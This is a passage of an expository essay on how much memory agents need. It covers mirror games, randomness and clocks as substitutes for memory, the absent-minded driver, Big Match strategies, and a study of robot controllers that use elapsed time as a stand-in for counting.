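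In the mirror game, Alice and Bob take turns naming numbers from 1 to N, where N is even and Alice goes first. Whoever repeats a number that either player has named loses, and the game is a draw if they use every number without a repeat. Bob can avoid losing by answering every x with N + 1 − x, which is always unused, so he only has to remember the number he just heard, which takes log2 N bits. Garg and Schneider proved in *The space complexity of mirror games* (2017) that Alice needs at least about 0.32N bits to guarantee a draw if she makes no random choices. For a million numbers, Bob needs 20 bits and Alice needs at least about 322,000.

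Their proof starts from two histories that leave Alice's memory in the same state, although different sets of numbers have been named. A number is disputed if it has been named in one history but not in the other. Bob avoids all disputed numbers. If an even number of disputed numbers is still free, Alice has to name one before Bob does. She names the same one in both histories, and in one of those histories it has already been named.

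Two histories can therefore share a memory state only if an odd number of the disputed numbers are still free. Elwyn Berlekamp proved in 1969 that at most N sets can all differ from one another in this way. The number of possible sets of used numbers at a given turn is exponential in N, so Alice needs exponentially many memory states.

The result changes if Alice has a random pairing of the numbers that Bob doesn't know. She can then mirror him, answering each number with its partner. She has trouble only when Bob names the partner of a number she opened with, because then she needs a new free number. In *A randomized strategy in the mirror game* (Feige, 2019), she splits the pairs into groups of increasing size and keeps a few running sums for each group, from which she can work out the last free numbers in it. She then draws with probability at least 1 − 1/N using on the order of (log N)³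 bits, or about 8,000 for a million numbers, ignoring the constant factor.

The pairing takes more than nine million bits to store, which Feige does not count because Alice only reads them. Menuhin and Naor point out in *Keep That Card in Mind* (2021) that a short key can generate a suitable pairing if Bob lacks the computing power to tell it from a random one.

In *Mirror Games Against an Open Book Player*, Magen and Naor (2022) studied the game when Bob can see Alice's memory. She may toss new coins at every turn, but he sees the results as soon as she does. Bob starts by playing random numbers. He then looks for a decoy, a set of numbers that would have left her memory in the same state and is about as likely as the set actually played. He avoids the numbers in both sets. If the parity is right, Alice has to pick from them first, and she loses about half the time because she can't tell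 from her memory which set was played. By preparing several decoys, Bob beats an Alice who has N/(8c) bits of memory with probability close to 1 − 2^(−c/2) when N is large. For a million numbers and c = 20, she has 6,250 bits and loses about 99.9% of the time.

Whether an opponent can see an agent's memory can thus matter as much as the memory's size. However, Bob's search for decoys takes exponential time, and Magen and Naor leave open whether a faster method exists.

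### Which real tasks have this form

All these results depend on information that is large, can't be replaced by a short summary, and can't be seen again without extra work. The agent's answer can still be short. Hao, Huang and Liu (2026), in *On the Need for (Quantum) Memory with Short Outputs*, constructed a problem that an agent can solve with the fewest possible look-ups only if it has exponential memory, even though its output is exponentially smaller than that memory.

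Some everyday tasks resemble these provable cases. A clerk who sees each of a million invoices only once and must catch every duplicate has to record nearly all the invoice numbers if they follow no pattern. An agent that must break an unfamiliar code by watching traffic faces much the same problem as Raz's learner. But a clerk can usually search the ledger, and an agent answering questions about a contract can usually reopen it, so neither has to remember everything. Other tasks need little memory even in a single pass. Averaging a million temperature readings, for example, takes only a running total and a count.

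Most real information also has patterns, and an agent whose fixed rule already contains those patterns only has to store what it can't predict. Random strings are the worst case because nothing in them is predictable. They occur naturally in passwords, keys and serial numbers. Elsewhere, they appear mostly when someone uses them to make an agent's memory fail, as Alice and Bob do.

The thresholds are also low for today's hardware. An agent with ten gigabytes of memory falls below n²/25 bits only if the hidden parity rule has more than about 1.4 million switches. A cap that blocked a thousand-switch rule would have to keep everything the agent carries from one step to the next under five kilobytes, about two pages of plain text.

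## Randomness in place of memory

A learner with too little memory fails at parity learning even if it can make random choices. Many ordinary goals are easier to achieve with limited memory, and for some of them random choices can replace memory entirely. These goals are the first evidence that other resources can make up for a limit on memory.

### A coin in the hall

The robot that must keep visiting the kitchen and the bedroom forever can replace its one bit of memory with a fair coin, which it tosses whenever it is in the hall. The probability that it misses the bedroom on n trips in a row is 2^−n, which tends to zero as n grows, so with probability 1 it keeps returning to the bedroom, and likewise to the kitchen. Randour notes that the coin can be biased, as long as both sides can come up.

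The robot loses certainty because it could keep choosing the kitchen forever, although the probability of this is zero. There is also no limit on how long it may stay away from a room. An alternating robot never visits the same room twice in a row, whereas the robot with the coin makes ten trips in a row to the kitchen about once in a thousand tries, and over an endless run, gaps of every length occur. If the objective were never to miss the bedroom ten times in a row, the alternating robot would achieve it and the robot with the coin would fail with probability 1.

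Using a coin instead of memory slows the robot more as the rooms get further apart. Suppose the rooms are at opposite ends of a corridor 100 steps long. A robot with one bit of memory remembers which end it is heading for and crosses in 100 steps. A robot without memory can't tell which end it came from, so with a fair coin it wanders back and forth and takes an average of 100², or 10,000, steps to cross. No other odds make the average round trip shorter.

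An agent under a strict memory cap would also need an outside source of randomness. Software usually gets its random numbers from a generator that updates an internal state each time it produces one, and an agent that carries this state from step to step has memory.

### How many memory states chance saves

Krishnendu Chatterjee, Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger proved in 2004 that random choices can replace all memory for upward-closed Muller objectives. A Muller objective specifies which sets of colours may come up infinitely often, and it is upward-closed if adding colours to a winning set always gives another winning set. "Visit both rooms forever" is upward-closed, because an agent that also visits the garden still wins. For these objectives, an agent that can win with probability 1 can do so without memory by randomizing its moves, even against an opponent.

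The agent picks at random among the moves that keep it where it can still win. In an upward-closed objective, every subset of a losing set of colours also loses, so the agent cannot win from a place where the opponent can confine the play to a losing set. This means that from every place where the agent can win, some plan gives it a chance of reaching a colour outside any given losing set. Random moves follow that plan with at least some fixed positive probability. The agent gets infinitely many attempts, so with probability 1 it keeps escaping from every losing set.

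In *Random Fruits on the Zielonka Tree*, Florian Horn found exactly how much memory randomness saves for every Muller objective. Without randomness, each losing set directly below a winning set on the Zielonka tree adds its own count. Horn's rule changes only this step, so that those losing sets with nothing below them add 1 in total.

For example, suppose the robot must visit both rooms forever and, if an alarm rings infinitely often, someone must also reset it infinitely often. This is Horn's running example, with names in place of letters. The counts, from the bottom of the tree up, are:

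| Set of recurring events | Outcome | States without chance | States with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| {kitchen} and {bedroom} | Both lose | 1 each | 1 between them |
| {kitchen, bedroom} | Wins | 2 | 1 |
| {kitchen, bedroom, alarm} | Loses | 2 | 1 |
| {bedroom, reset, alarm} and {kitchen, reset, alarm} | Both lose | 1 each | 1 between them |
| All four | Wins | 4 | 2 |

A small game shows where these numbers come from. The robot can leave the hall by an open door or a quiet door. If it takes the open door, it chooses which room to visit, but the child may set off the alarm. If it takes the quiet door, the child must either let it visit a room of its choice in silence or reset the alarm and send it back to the hall.

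A robot without memory cannot win, whatever odds it uses. If it sometimes takes the open door, the child sets off the alarm there every time and never resets it. If it always takes the quiet door, the child always sends it back. With two memory states, the robot can use the quiet door until the child resets the alarm, use the open door once, and then return to the quiet door. It tosses a coin to choose the room. Without the coin, it must also remember which room to visit next, whichever door it is using, so it needs four states.

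Horn proves that his count of memory states is always enough for the agent to win with probability 1 if it can do so at all, and that for each objective some game requires that many. The agent can use chance in place of all its memory exactly when every winning set in the tree has either a single set below it or only sets with nothing below them. Horn also shows that in every Muller objective, at least one of the two players saves no memory by using chance; in the alarm game, that player is the child.

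Strategies that use randomness can still need many memory states. Rupak Majumdar showed in 2003 that for any number of colours n, there is a Muller game in which every strategy that wins with probability 1 needs at least (n/2)! memory states.

### Batteries and averages

The trade works less well for goals that involve running totals. Chatterjee, Randour and Raskin (2012), in *Strategy Synthesis for Multi-Dimensional Quantitative Objectives*, asked when an agent with chance and no memory can win with probability 1 wherever an agent with finite memory and no chance can win. Their answers are:

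| Objective | Agent alone | Against an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Several energy objectives, or energy with parity | No | No |
| Several mean payoffs, with or without parity | Yes | No |
| One mean payoff with parity | Yes | Yes |

If an energy objective fails, it fails after finitely many steps, so any failure that an agent's random choices allow has a positive probability. An agent that wins with probability 1 must therefore win however those choices turn out, so it could fix their results in advance and still win. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that randomness does not reduce the memory an agent needs for energy objectives.

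For example, the robot that must charge for N steps before each trip can decide at random, at each step, whether to leave the dock. It may leave at once with an empty battery, but a low probability of leaving at each step makes this unlikely. If N is 100 and that probability is 1/100,000, the risk of leaving too early on the first trip is about 0.1%. However, the robot waits 100,000 steps on average instead of 100. If the battery has no upper limit, spare charge builds up, and the risk of ever running out is still only about 0.1%. If the battery holds only 100 units, every trip carries a 0.1% risk, and the robot eventually runs out.

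A mean payoff depends on how often each move occurs in the long run, not on the order of the moves. An agent on its own can therefore match the frequencies of a strategy that uses memory by choosing its moves at random. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step of cleaning the kitchen and loses 1 on each step of a two-step trip to empty its bin, and it must keep making these trips forever. If it cleans for eight steps before each trip, it averages (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6, and it needs nine memory states to count the steps. A robot that leaves with probability 1/9 at each decision also cleans for eight steps on average between trips. Its long-run average is also 0.6 with probability 1, and it needs no memory.

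An opponent can prevent randomness from replacing memory when there are several scores. Suppose that in each round the child moves a point from one room's score to the other's, and then the robot does the same. The robot wants neither score's long-run average to fall below zero. If it remembers the child's last move, which takes one bit, it can always reverse that move. If it doesn't, it can only move a point to the kitchen with some fixed probability p, and to the bedroom otherwise. When p is at least 1/2, the child can always move a point to the kitchen too, and the bedroom loses at least one point per round on average. When p is below 1/2, the child can always move a point to the bedroom, and the kitchen loses more than one point per round on average.

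### One toss at the start or a toss at every step

An agent can choose at random at each decision, which game theorists call a behavioural strategy, or it can draw a complete plan at random at the start and follow it, which they call a mixed strategy. Kuhn proved that every strategy of one kind has an exact equivalent of the other kind if the agent has perfect recall, meaning it never forgets anything it has observed or done.

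An agent that tosses coins at every step can imitate one that draws a whole plan at random at the start. At each step, it takes each action with the probability that a plan drawn from those that fit its past actions would take it. For instance, if the plan is equally likely to be "always kitchen" or "always bedroom", the imitating agent tosses a fair coin on its first trip and repeats that choice forever. Conversely, an agent that randomizes only at the start can imitate one that tosses coins at every step by making all the tosses in advance and storing the results.

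That second imitation can require an infinitely long list. *Different strokes in randomised strategies* (Main and Randour, 2022) shows that it fails for finite memory. If a machine with M memory states uses chance only to choose its initial state, it can follow at most M routes through the flat, so at least one has probability 1/M or more. The machine therefore can't imitate a robot that tosses a coin in the hall forever, which gives every endless route probability zero. This difference can decide whether the robot succeeds. If it must visit both the kitchen and the bedroom but has no memory beyond an initial random choice between "always kitchen" and "always bedroom", it fails either way.

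Main and Randour classify finite-memory strategies by which parts are random: the initial memory state, the actions, or the memory updates.

| Where chance enters | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| Start only | Follow one of finitely many fixed plans |
| Actions only | All of the above, and toss a coin forever |
| Start and actions | All of the above, and be ready to act at every step yet possibly never do so |
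| Updates only | Become ready again in this way after each act, but not randomise its first action |
| Updates, together with the start or the actions | Everything that any finite-memory strategy can do |

The third row is the least obvious. Suppose a robot stands next to a light switch and starts in one of two memory states, chosen at random with equal probability. In one state it never touches the switch, and in the other it tosses a coin at every step and presses the switch on heads. After k steps without a press, the probability that it presses at the next step is 1/(2(2^k + 1)). This is 1/4 at the start and 1/2,050 after ten steps without a press. The probability never reaches zero, yet the robot has a 1/2 chance of never pressing the switch.

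A robot with finite memory that uses chance only in its actions cannot behave like this. If it has some chance of pressing the switch at each step, that chance never falls below some fixed positive number, because the robot has only finitely many memory states. It therefore presses the switch eventually, with probability 1.

Moving chance from one place to another can also cost memory. Suppose a player secretly draws a number from 1 to 20, truthfully answers questions such as "is it 7?", and finally reveals the number. If the player draws it at the start, twenty memory states are enough. A player who uses chance only in its answers can delay the draw, but must remember which numbers it has already ruled out. Main and Randour prove with a game of this form that imitating n states can take at least 2^n − 1, which is 1,048,575 here. If the updates may be random, one extra state is always enough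 to replace a random start. (Random updates matter most against an opponent who adapts.)

In these comparisons, two strategies are equivalent only if they give every possible course of events exactly the same probability. Randour points out that the differences may not matter for a particular kind of goal.

### The absent-minded driver

Kuhn's theorem also fails when an agent forgets what it has already done. The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver on a motorway will come to two identical exits. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. At each exit, the driver cannot remember whether he has already passed one.

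Without chance, he must do the same thing at both exits. Always leaving earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. Drawing one of these two plans at the start cannot earn more than 1 on average. But if he tosses a coin at each exit and continues with probability p, he expects

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* shows that continuing with probability 2/3 earns 4/3 on average, which is 1/3 more than the driver can earn without a coin. One bit of memory would add much more, because a driver who knew which exit he was at would always earn 4.

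Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that a lone agent with perfect recall never needs to randomise to maximise its expected payoff. By Kuhn's theorem, tossing coins along the way is equivalent to picking a plan at random at the start, and the average payoff of the plans cannot exceed that of the best one. The driver's coin tosses are not equivalent to picking a plan at random, because they can make him continue at one exit and leave at the other, which no plan available to him does.

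The rule applies only to a single expected payoff. If the robot can't leave the kitchen or the bedroom once it enters, and it must reach each with probability at least 1/2, it has to choose between them at random, however good its memory is.

Tewolde and colleagues argue that AI agents can easily be in the driver's position. A system may have to delete private data after using it, or the same program may run as many copies that can't communicate. In one of their examples, a recommendation system runs separately on many phones to learn what people like. If every copy follows the same fixed rule, all users see the same content and the system learns little, whereas if each copy chooses at random, the system can try many kinds of content at once.

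### How the driver should reason

The example started a dispute about whether the driver should stick to his plan once he is on the road. Suppose he plans to continue at both exits, which is the best plan if he can't flip a coin. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving then seems to be worth 2, the average of 0 and 4, while continuing is worth 1. He wants to change his plan although he has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences are the same.

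Piccione and Rubinstein also noticed that the driver's reasoning is circular, in a passage that the web note *paradox of the absentminded driver* reproduces. If he is the sort of driver who leaves, he would already have left at the first exit, so he must be there now and should continue.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the driver faces different considerations on the road than when planning, but without inconsistency. Their follow-up, *The Forgetful Passenger*, repeats that the best decision when planning is also best at the exits. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein answered that they had aimed to expose problems in the standard model of forgetful agents.

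Much of the disagreement is about what the driver controls when he makes a choice. Tewolde and colleagues describe two consistent answers, each requiring a different way of forming beliefs.

On the causal answer, his choice affects only the exit he is at now, and his beliefs should reflect how often he is at each exit. If he continues with probability 2/3, he reaches the first exit on every journey and the second on two thirds of them, so he believes with probability 0.6 that he is at the first. Leaving now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 on average. Continuing is worth 2 at the first exit, assuming he follows his plan at the second, and 1 at the second, for an average of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Since the two are equal, he has no reason to abandon his plan.

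On the evidential answer, whatever he chooses now he also chooses at the other exit. His beliefs should then depend only on whether a journey reaches an exit at all. Every journey does, so he has learned nothing. His expected payoff is still 4p − 3p², and the best p is still 2/3.

The trouble arises when he combines parts of both. If he believes with probability 0.6 that he is at the first exit, and also assumes that his choice applies at both exits, he maximises 0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p). This is highest at p = 1/3, so he would abandon the best plan.

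Under either consistent answer, a driver who already has the best plan will keep to it, but an agent is not guaranteed to find that plan. In another of Tewolde and colleagues' games, the best plan earns 1.25, but an agent that reasons evidentially can get stuck at 1, and one that reasons causally can get stuck at 0. The causal agent can get stuck because the large payoff requires different actions at two moments it cannot tell apart, and changing its action at only one of them gains nothing.

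### The difficulty of finding the right odds

One line of calculus is enough to find the driver's best odds, but in general the best odds are hard to compute. A forgetful agent's expected payoff is a polynomial in its action probabilities, such as 4p − 3p². Tewolde and colleagues show that any polynomial can arise this way, so finding the best strategy is as hard as maximising an arbitrary polynomial over probabilities. Deciding whether the agent can reach a given expected payoff is NP-hard, even if it can never tell any of its decisions apart. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can approximate the best payoff to every desired accuracy. For a lone agent with perfect recall, by contrast, an algorithm can find the best strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree.

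The problem is NP-hard even if the agent never faces the same decision twice in one run. Suppose chance picks one requirement from a long list, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The agent must give a value for each of the three variables in turn, seeing only the variable's name and remembering none of its earlier answers. It earns 1 if its answers meet the requirement. It can be sure of earning 1 only if a single assignment of values meets every requirement on the list, and finding such an assignment is the NP-hard problem 3-SAT. An agent that remembered which requirement was chosen could easily meet each one separately.

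A strategy that a causal reasoner would not want to change is probably easier to find. Tewolde and colleagues show that these strategies are exactly the points that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum, so a designer can look for them with gradient descent. For a large class of games, finding one is complete for CLS, a class of local search problems that cannot be NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP. However, the strategy found may be one on which an agent gets stuck.

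A designer or a training process can find the odds in advance and build them into the fixed rule, so the driver needs only the number 2/3 and a way to choose at random.

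## What a clock can replace when an opponent adapts

A clock, like a coin flip, can sometimes replace memory. It doesn't record what happened, but it lets an agent change how it acts over time, which some goals require.

### Taking ever smaller risks

A lone agent that must visit a target infinitely often (a Büchi objective) needs neither memory nor a clock in a finite world it can see. *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2019) studies the same goal in infinite worlds. One of its examples amounts to a slot machine with infinitely many levers. Lever i pays out with probability 2^−i, breaks the machine for good with probability 3^−i, and otherwise does nothing. The agent must win infinitely many payouts.

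As with the lift the robot could not see, an agent with finite memory eventually fails because it can't keep lowering its risk. With a clock, it can make 2^10 pulls of lever 10, then 2^11 pulls of lever 11, and so on. Each lever then pays out once on average, and the total risk of breaking the machine is at most (2/3)^10 + (2/3)^11 + …, or about 5%. The agent can make this risk arbitrarily small by starting with a higher-numbered lever.

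In 1979 T. P. Hill asked whether a clock is always enough for a near-optimal result. Kiefer and colleagues found a world in which it isn't. The agent passes a series of sections and enters section n with probability 1/n. Inside a section it gets several opportunities to try for the target, each with some risk of ruin. One success per section is enough, but the agent's position doesn't show whether it has already succeeded there. A clock adds no information, because the agent can reach each position at only one time.

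Without memory, the agent's probability of ruin in a section is at least 0.008 times its probability of success. To succeed infinitely often, it needs the sum of the success probabilities, each multiplied by 1/n, to be infinite, and to survive, it needs the same sum for the ruin probabilities to be finite. It can't meet both conditions, because the second sum is at least 0.008 times the first. An agent with one bit of memory can record that it has succeeded in the current section and take no more risks until the next one.

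Kiefer and colleagues also prove that a clock and one extra bit are enough for a near-optimal result in any world with countably many states. Roughly, the clock divides time into phases, each allowing less risk than the last, and the bit records whether the agent has reached the target in the current phase.

### An opponent with a snowball

When an opponent moves at the same time as the agent, the agent may need both the clock and the bit, even in a finite world. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Strategy Complexity of Büchi and Transience Objectives in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, along with the fact that the two together are again enough. The bit can be public, meaning the opponent can see it.

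In the repeated Snowball game, for example, a runner crouches behind a wall, and an opponent holds one snowball. At each step, the runner hides or runs while the opponent throws or waits. The runner loses by running while the opponent throws. The runner gets home by running while the opponent waits, or by running after the opponent has thrown the snowball at the wall while the runner hid. Then the runner goes back behind the wall, the opponent gets a new snowball, and the game repeats. To win, the runner must get home infinitely often.

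If the runner has only a clock, some opponent makes it fail with probability 1. Let p_t be the probability that the runner runs at step t. If these probabilities add up to infinity, an opponent who throws at every step eventually hits the runner. If their sum is finite, the runner runs only finitely often, so against an opponent who never throws, it stays behind the wall from some step on.

With one more bit, the runner can divide time into long blocks and, in block i, run with probability 0.01 × 2^−i at each step until getting home once. The runner then sets the bit and hides for the rest of the block. Only one throw per block can do harm, so the total risk is at most 1%. If the blocks are long enough, the runner otherwise gets home infinitely often with probability 1.

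### The Big Match

A clock and a public bit are enough for the Snowball game, which requires only occasional success, but not for the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957 and which requires a good average payoff. At each step of the Big Match, the opponent secretly chooses 0 or 1, and the predictor guesses which. Guessing 0 keeps the game going, but the first time the predictor guesses 1, the result of that guess becomes its payoff at every later step.

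| | Opponent chooses 0 | Opponent chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor guesses 0 | 1, and play continues | 0, and play continues |
| Predictor guesses 1 | 0 forever | 1 forever |

The value of the game is 1/2. The opponent can hold the predictor's expected payoff to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin at every step, which requires no memory or clock. Neyman (2026), in *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges*, gives a short proof that no opponent can do better against a predictor who knows the opponent's strategy. This predictor guesses 0 until the first step at which 1 is more likely than 0, and guesses 1 there. If there is no such step, it always guesses 0. Its expected payoff is at least 1/2 at every step.

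The predictor has to do nearly as well without knowing the opponent's strategy. If it knows when the game ends, a clock is enough. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman give the rule in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory*: when k steps remain, the predictor guesses 1 with probability 1/(k + 1). If later payoffs count for less, it is enough to guess 1 with a fixed probability, which is about 1% when payoffs shrink by 1% per step.

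Neither method works if the predictor needs a good average score over every sufficiently long game without knowing the game's length. If it guesses 1 with a fixed positive probability, it will eventually do so against an opponent who always chooses 0, and then score 0 forever. If it never guesses 1, it scores 0 against an opponent who always chooses 1.

A predictor with a clock can lower the probability over time, for instance to 1/t² at step t. But the probabilities after step 100 add up to only about 0.01, so the opponent can hold the long-run average to about 0.01 by choosing 0 for the first hundred steps and 1 from then on. If the probabilities add up to infinity instead, the opponent can always choose 0, as before. So for every clock-based strategy, some opponent can hold the predictor's average as close to 0 as it likes.

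David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson showed in 1968 that not every strategy is worthless. Hansen and colleagues point out that the argument above seems to imply the opposite. The principle of sunk cost suggests that past payoffs shouldn't affect what the predictor does next. If so, a clock would be as good as a full memory, and every strategy would be worthless.

### The Blackwell–Ferguson strategy

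The predictor keeps a tally m of how many more times the opponent has chosen 0 than 1. It guesses 1 with probability

1 / (m + M + 1)²,

where M is a whole number fixed in advance. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, explains the idea. An opponent who has often chosen 0 has been paying the predictor well, so the predictor has little reason to gamble. An opponent who has often chosen 1 has paid little, but has run the risk that the predictor guesses 1 and wins forever. The predictor makes that risk grow.

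Here is a game with M = 3. The last column gives the overall probability that the predictor first guesses 1 at that step.

| Step | Tally | Chance of guessing 1 | Opponent chooses | Payoff forever if the guess is 1 | Game freezes here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 6.25% |
| 2 | 1 | 1/25 | 1 | 1 | 3.75% |
| 3 | 0 | 1/16 | 1 | 1 | 5.6% |
| 4 | −1 | 1/9 | 1 | 1 | 9.4% |
| 5 | −2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 18.75% |
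| 6 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 56.25% |

This opponent switches back to 0 at the best possible time, the step at which the predictor is certain to guess 1. The predictor still wins forever with probability 37.5%, because it may have guessed 1 during the four steps before.

That figure is M/(2(M + 1)) for M = 3. Call this expression g(M). After the opponent chooses 1, the predictor continues as if M were one lower, and after a 0 as if M were one higher. The guessing probability makes both choices worth the same:

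- The opponent chooses 1: 1/(M + 1)² + (1 − 1/(M + 1)²) · g(M − 1) = g(M).
- The opponent chooses 0: (1 − 1/(M + 1)²) · g(M + 1) = g(M).

If the game never freezes, the predictor does about as well or better. The tally can't fall below −M without forcing a guess of 1, so the opponent has chosen 0 at least nearly half the time. Renault proves that the average over the first T steps is at least g(M) − M/(2T). With M = 99 and T = 10,000, this bound is 0.49.

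The guarantee covers averages from the first step onwards, so it doesn't rule out long losing streaks. After choosing 0 a million times, an opponent can choose 1 for the next 500,000 steps with less than a 0.001% risk that the predictor wins forever. Neyman shows that this weakness is general. Under some ways of averaging, which count only stretches that keep getting longer and starting later, the predictor can't guarantee anything above 0. A lone agent in a finite, visible world doesn't have this problem, because one memoryless strategy is optimal for all averages of this family.

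The predictor needs its tally only because the opponent may adapt. Suppose the opponent instead chooses 1 with the same unknown probability q at every step. The predictor can then guess 1 with probability 1/2 at the first step and never guess 1 after that. Its expected payoff at every step is q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2, whatever q is. But *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) shows that if the opponent has one extra action in the Big Match, no clock-based strategy is near-optimal, even against opponents whose odds never change.

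### From a million memory states to two

After n steps the tally can take about n values, so the Blackwell–Ferguson strategy needs a number of memory states proportional to n. In 1981 Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved that every finite stochastic game has near-optimal strategies that use the same order of memory states. At each step, the player acts as if future payoffs shrank at a fixed rate, then adjusts that rate to become more patient after good payoffs and less patient after bad ones.

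Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký (2016), in *The Big Match in Small Space*, reduced the number of memory states used for the Big Match to a power of log n, with probability close to 1. Their predictor records only a random sample of the opponent's choices and guesses 0 at all other steps. But strategies that use fewer states must use smaller probabilities, and a machine that has only a fair coin may need extra memory to produce an event with a probability as low as one in a million.

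Two memory states are enough if the predictor also has a clock and the opponent can't see its memory. The strategy by Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman divides play into epochs, and the clock shows the current step within the epoch. The predictor's one bit is "on" at the start of each epoch. While the bit is on, the predictor guesses 1 with a probability that depends on the clock and rises towards the end of the epoch. It also checks a few of the opponent's choices at random, and if it finds a 0, it switches the bit off and guesses 0 until the next epoch.

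In an epoch of s steps, the probability that the predictor first guesses 1 at a given step is

ε · (1 − ε)^(s − 1 + d),

where d is how many more times the opponent has chosen 0 than 1 so far in the epoch. The predictor therefore reacts to the tally, as in the Blackwell–Ferguson strategy, but doesn't store it. The tally affects only the probability that the bit is still on. An opponent who could see the bit switch off would know that choosing 1 was safe for the rest of the epoch.

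The result is about the very long run. With ε = 0.1, the published strategy guesses 0 for roughly 10^23 steps before it takes any risk.

### What the opponent can see

If a predictor updates its memory without randomness, an opponent who knows its strategy can work out the current memory state from the moves. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025), in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, ask how much memory a player needs when the opponent sees every memory state. For every finite stochastic game, they construct near-optimal strategies that need no clock and, with probability close to 1, use at most a constant multiple of log n memory states in the first n steps.

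The player stores an approximate running score instead of an exact one. For ε = 0.1, each value it can store is slightly more than 1% above the one before. When the exact score would rise by 1, the player moves up to the next value only with a small probability, chosen so that the stored score is right on average. Near a score of 10,000, that probability is about 0.9%. By the paper's bound, a million steps take about 5,000 memory states, or 13 bits, compared with 20 bits for an exact tally. A trillion steps take 14 bits, compared with 40 for an exact tally.

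No fixed number of public states is enough in the Big Match, even with a clock. Suppose the opponent starts with the plan "always choose 0". If the predictor still earns well late in the game, it must often be in some memory state where it correctly guesses 0. It can hardly ever guess 1 there, or it would already have frozen the game at 0. From some step on, the opponent can therefore choose 1 in that memory state at little risk.

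Repeating this reasoning gives the opponent a list of plans, each adding more such switches. At any one late step, a predictor with m memory states can get a substantial payoff against at most m + 1 of these plans. An opponent who picks a plan at random from a long enough list therefore keeps the predictor's average payoff close to 0. For m = 2, a list of 300 plans can keep it to about 0.02.

If the predictor has no clock and updates its memory without randomness, its number of states must grow at least in proportion to n. The same update rule applies at every step, so if one step makes no new memory state reachable, no later step will either. The predictor would then have only finitely many states, which would make it worthless.

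Together, these results give separate prices for memory, time, chance and secrecy in the Big Match:

| Clock | Memory updates | Opponent sees the memory | Memory states for n steps | Guaranteed long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | – | – | One | 0 |
| No | Random | No | Any fixed number | 0 |
| Yes | Random | Yes | Any fixed number | 0 |
| Yes | Without chance | Yes | Any fixed number | 0 |
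| Yes | Random | No | Two | Nearly 1/2 |
| No | Random | Yes | Order of log n | Nearly 1/2 |
| No | Without chance | Yes | Order of n | Nearly 1/2 |

Two states are enough only if the predictor also has a clock, random updates and secrecy. If any one of these is missing, no fixed number of states is enough. It is an open question whether a fixed number is enough in every stochastic game when all three are available.

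However, even the strategy in the table that needs the most memory uses only about twenty bits for a million steps, the same as a clock that counts to a million. A memory cap would have to be extremely tight to make a predictor fail in a game of realistic length.

The 2025 paper notes that if a strategy depends on keeping its memory private, every backup of that memory is another place where an opponent could read it. Backing up a public-memory strategy doesn't carry this risk, and it makes the system harder to disrupt.

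Random choices and private memory don't always reduce the number of memory states an agent needs. *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games* (2026) describes games in which an agent with both still needs 2^k memory states to win with probability 1. In effect, the agent has to match one of 2^k options. With fewer memory states, it keeps getting at least one option wrong a fixed share of the time, and the opponent can stick to that option without seeing the agent's memory.

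### A robot that counts seconds

A clock can replace a count of events only while the events keep a steady pace. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, tested whether trained robot controllers rely on such a pace. In one simulated task, a robot has to put a cube on a target a specified number of times, up to five, and then press a button. In another, it has to carry a cube back and forth between two targets up to three times and then stop. The scene looks much the same before each repetition, so the robot must remember how many it has done. The main controller they studied stores 32 camera frames, sampled evenly over the episode and stamped with the time.

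Zhang and An made the robot pause twice for five seconds. Nothing else in the scene changed, but success fell from 47 to 16 out of 50 episodes on the first task and from 44 to 10 on the second. Nearly all the failures came from stopping too early, and no episode that required two or more repetitions succeeded. When the robot paused but its memory left out the frames and the elapsed time, success returned to within three episodes of the original level, so the pause itself did not cause the drop.

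In tests without any pause, time stamps that ran 1.5 times too fast reduced success on the first task from 47 to 18, and every failure was an early press. Stamps that ran at half speed made the robot do extra repetitions. A controller would learn to rely on the time stamps because, in the training demonstrations, elapsed time alone predicts the number of completed repetitions 89% of the time on the first task and 80% on the second.

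Removing the time stamps didn't solve the problem. A controller trained without them still succeeded in only 21 and 14 of 50 episodes with pauses, because frames from the pauses filled part of its memory. Evenly sampled frames therefore act as a rough clock even without time stamps. Training with added pauses didn't help, and it made the controller worse at counting.

Changing what the memory stores worked better. Zhang and An removed from the memory stretches in which the world returned to an earlier state, which recovered at least half of the lost success without retraining. This filter relied on simulator signals that a real robot may not have. It also sometimes discarded real repetitions, because they too return the world to an earlier state. Another controller, which keeps a written record of completed sub-goals, was unaffected by long pauses on the first task.

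The evidence comes from simulations with scripted interruptions, which affected some controllers much more than others. Of two controllers that other groups had built, one fell from 50 successes to 47 when pauses were added to the first task, and the other fell from 50 to 7. A memory test with steadily paced tasks can't distinguish a controller that counts events from one that reads a clock, but a test with a few short pauses can.

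## Surroundings used as memory

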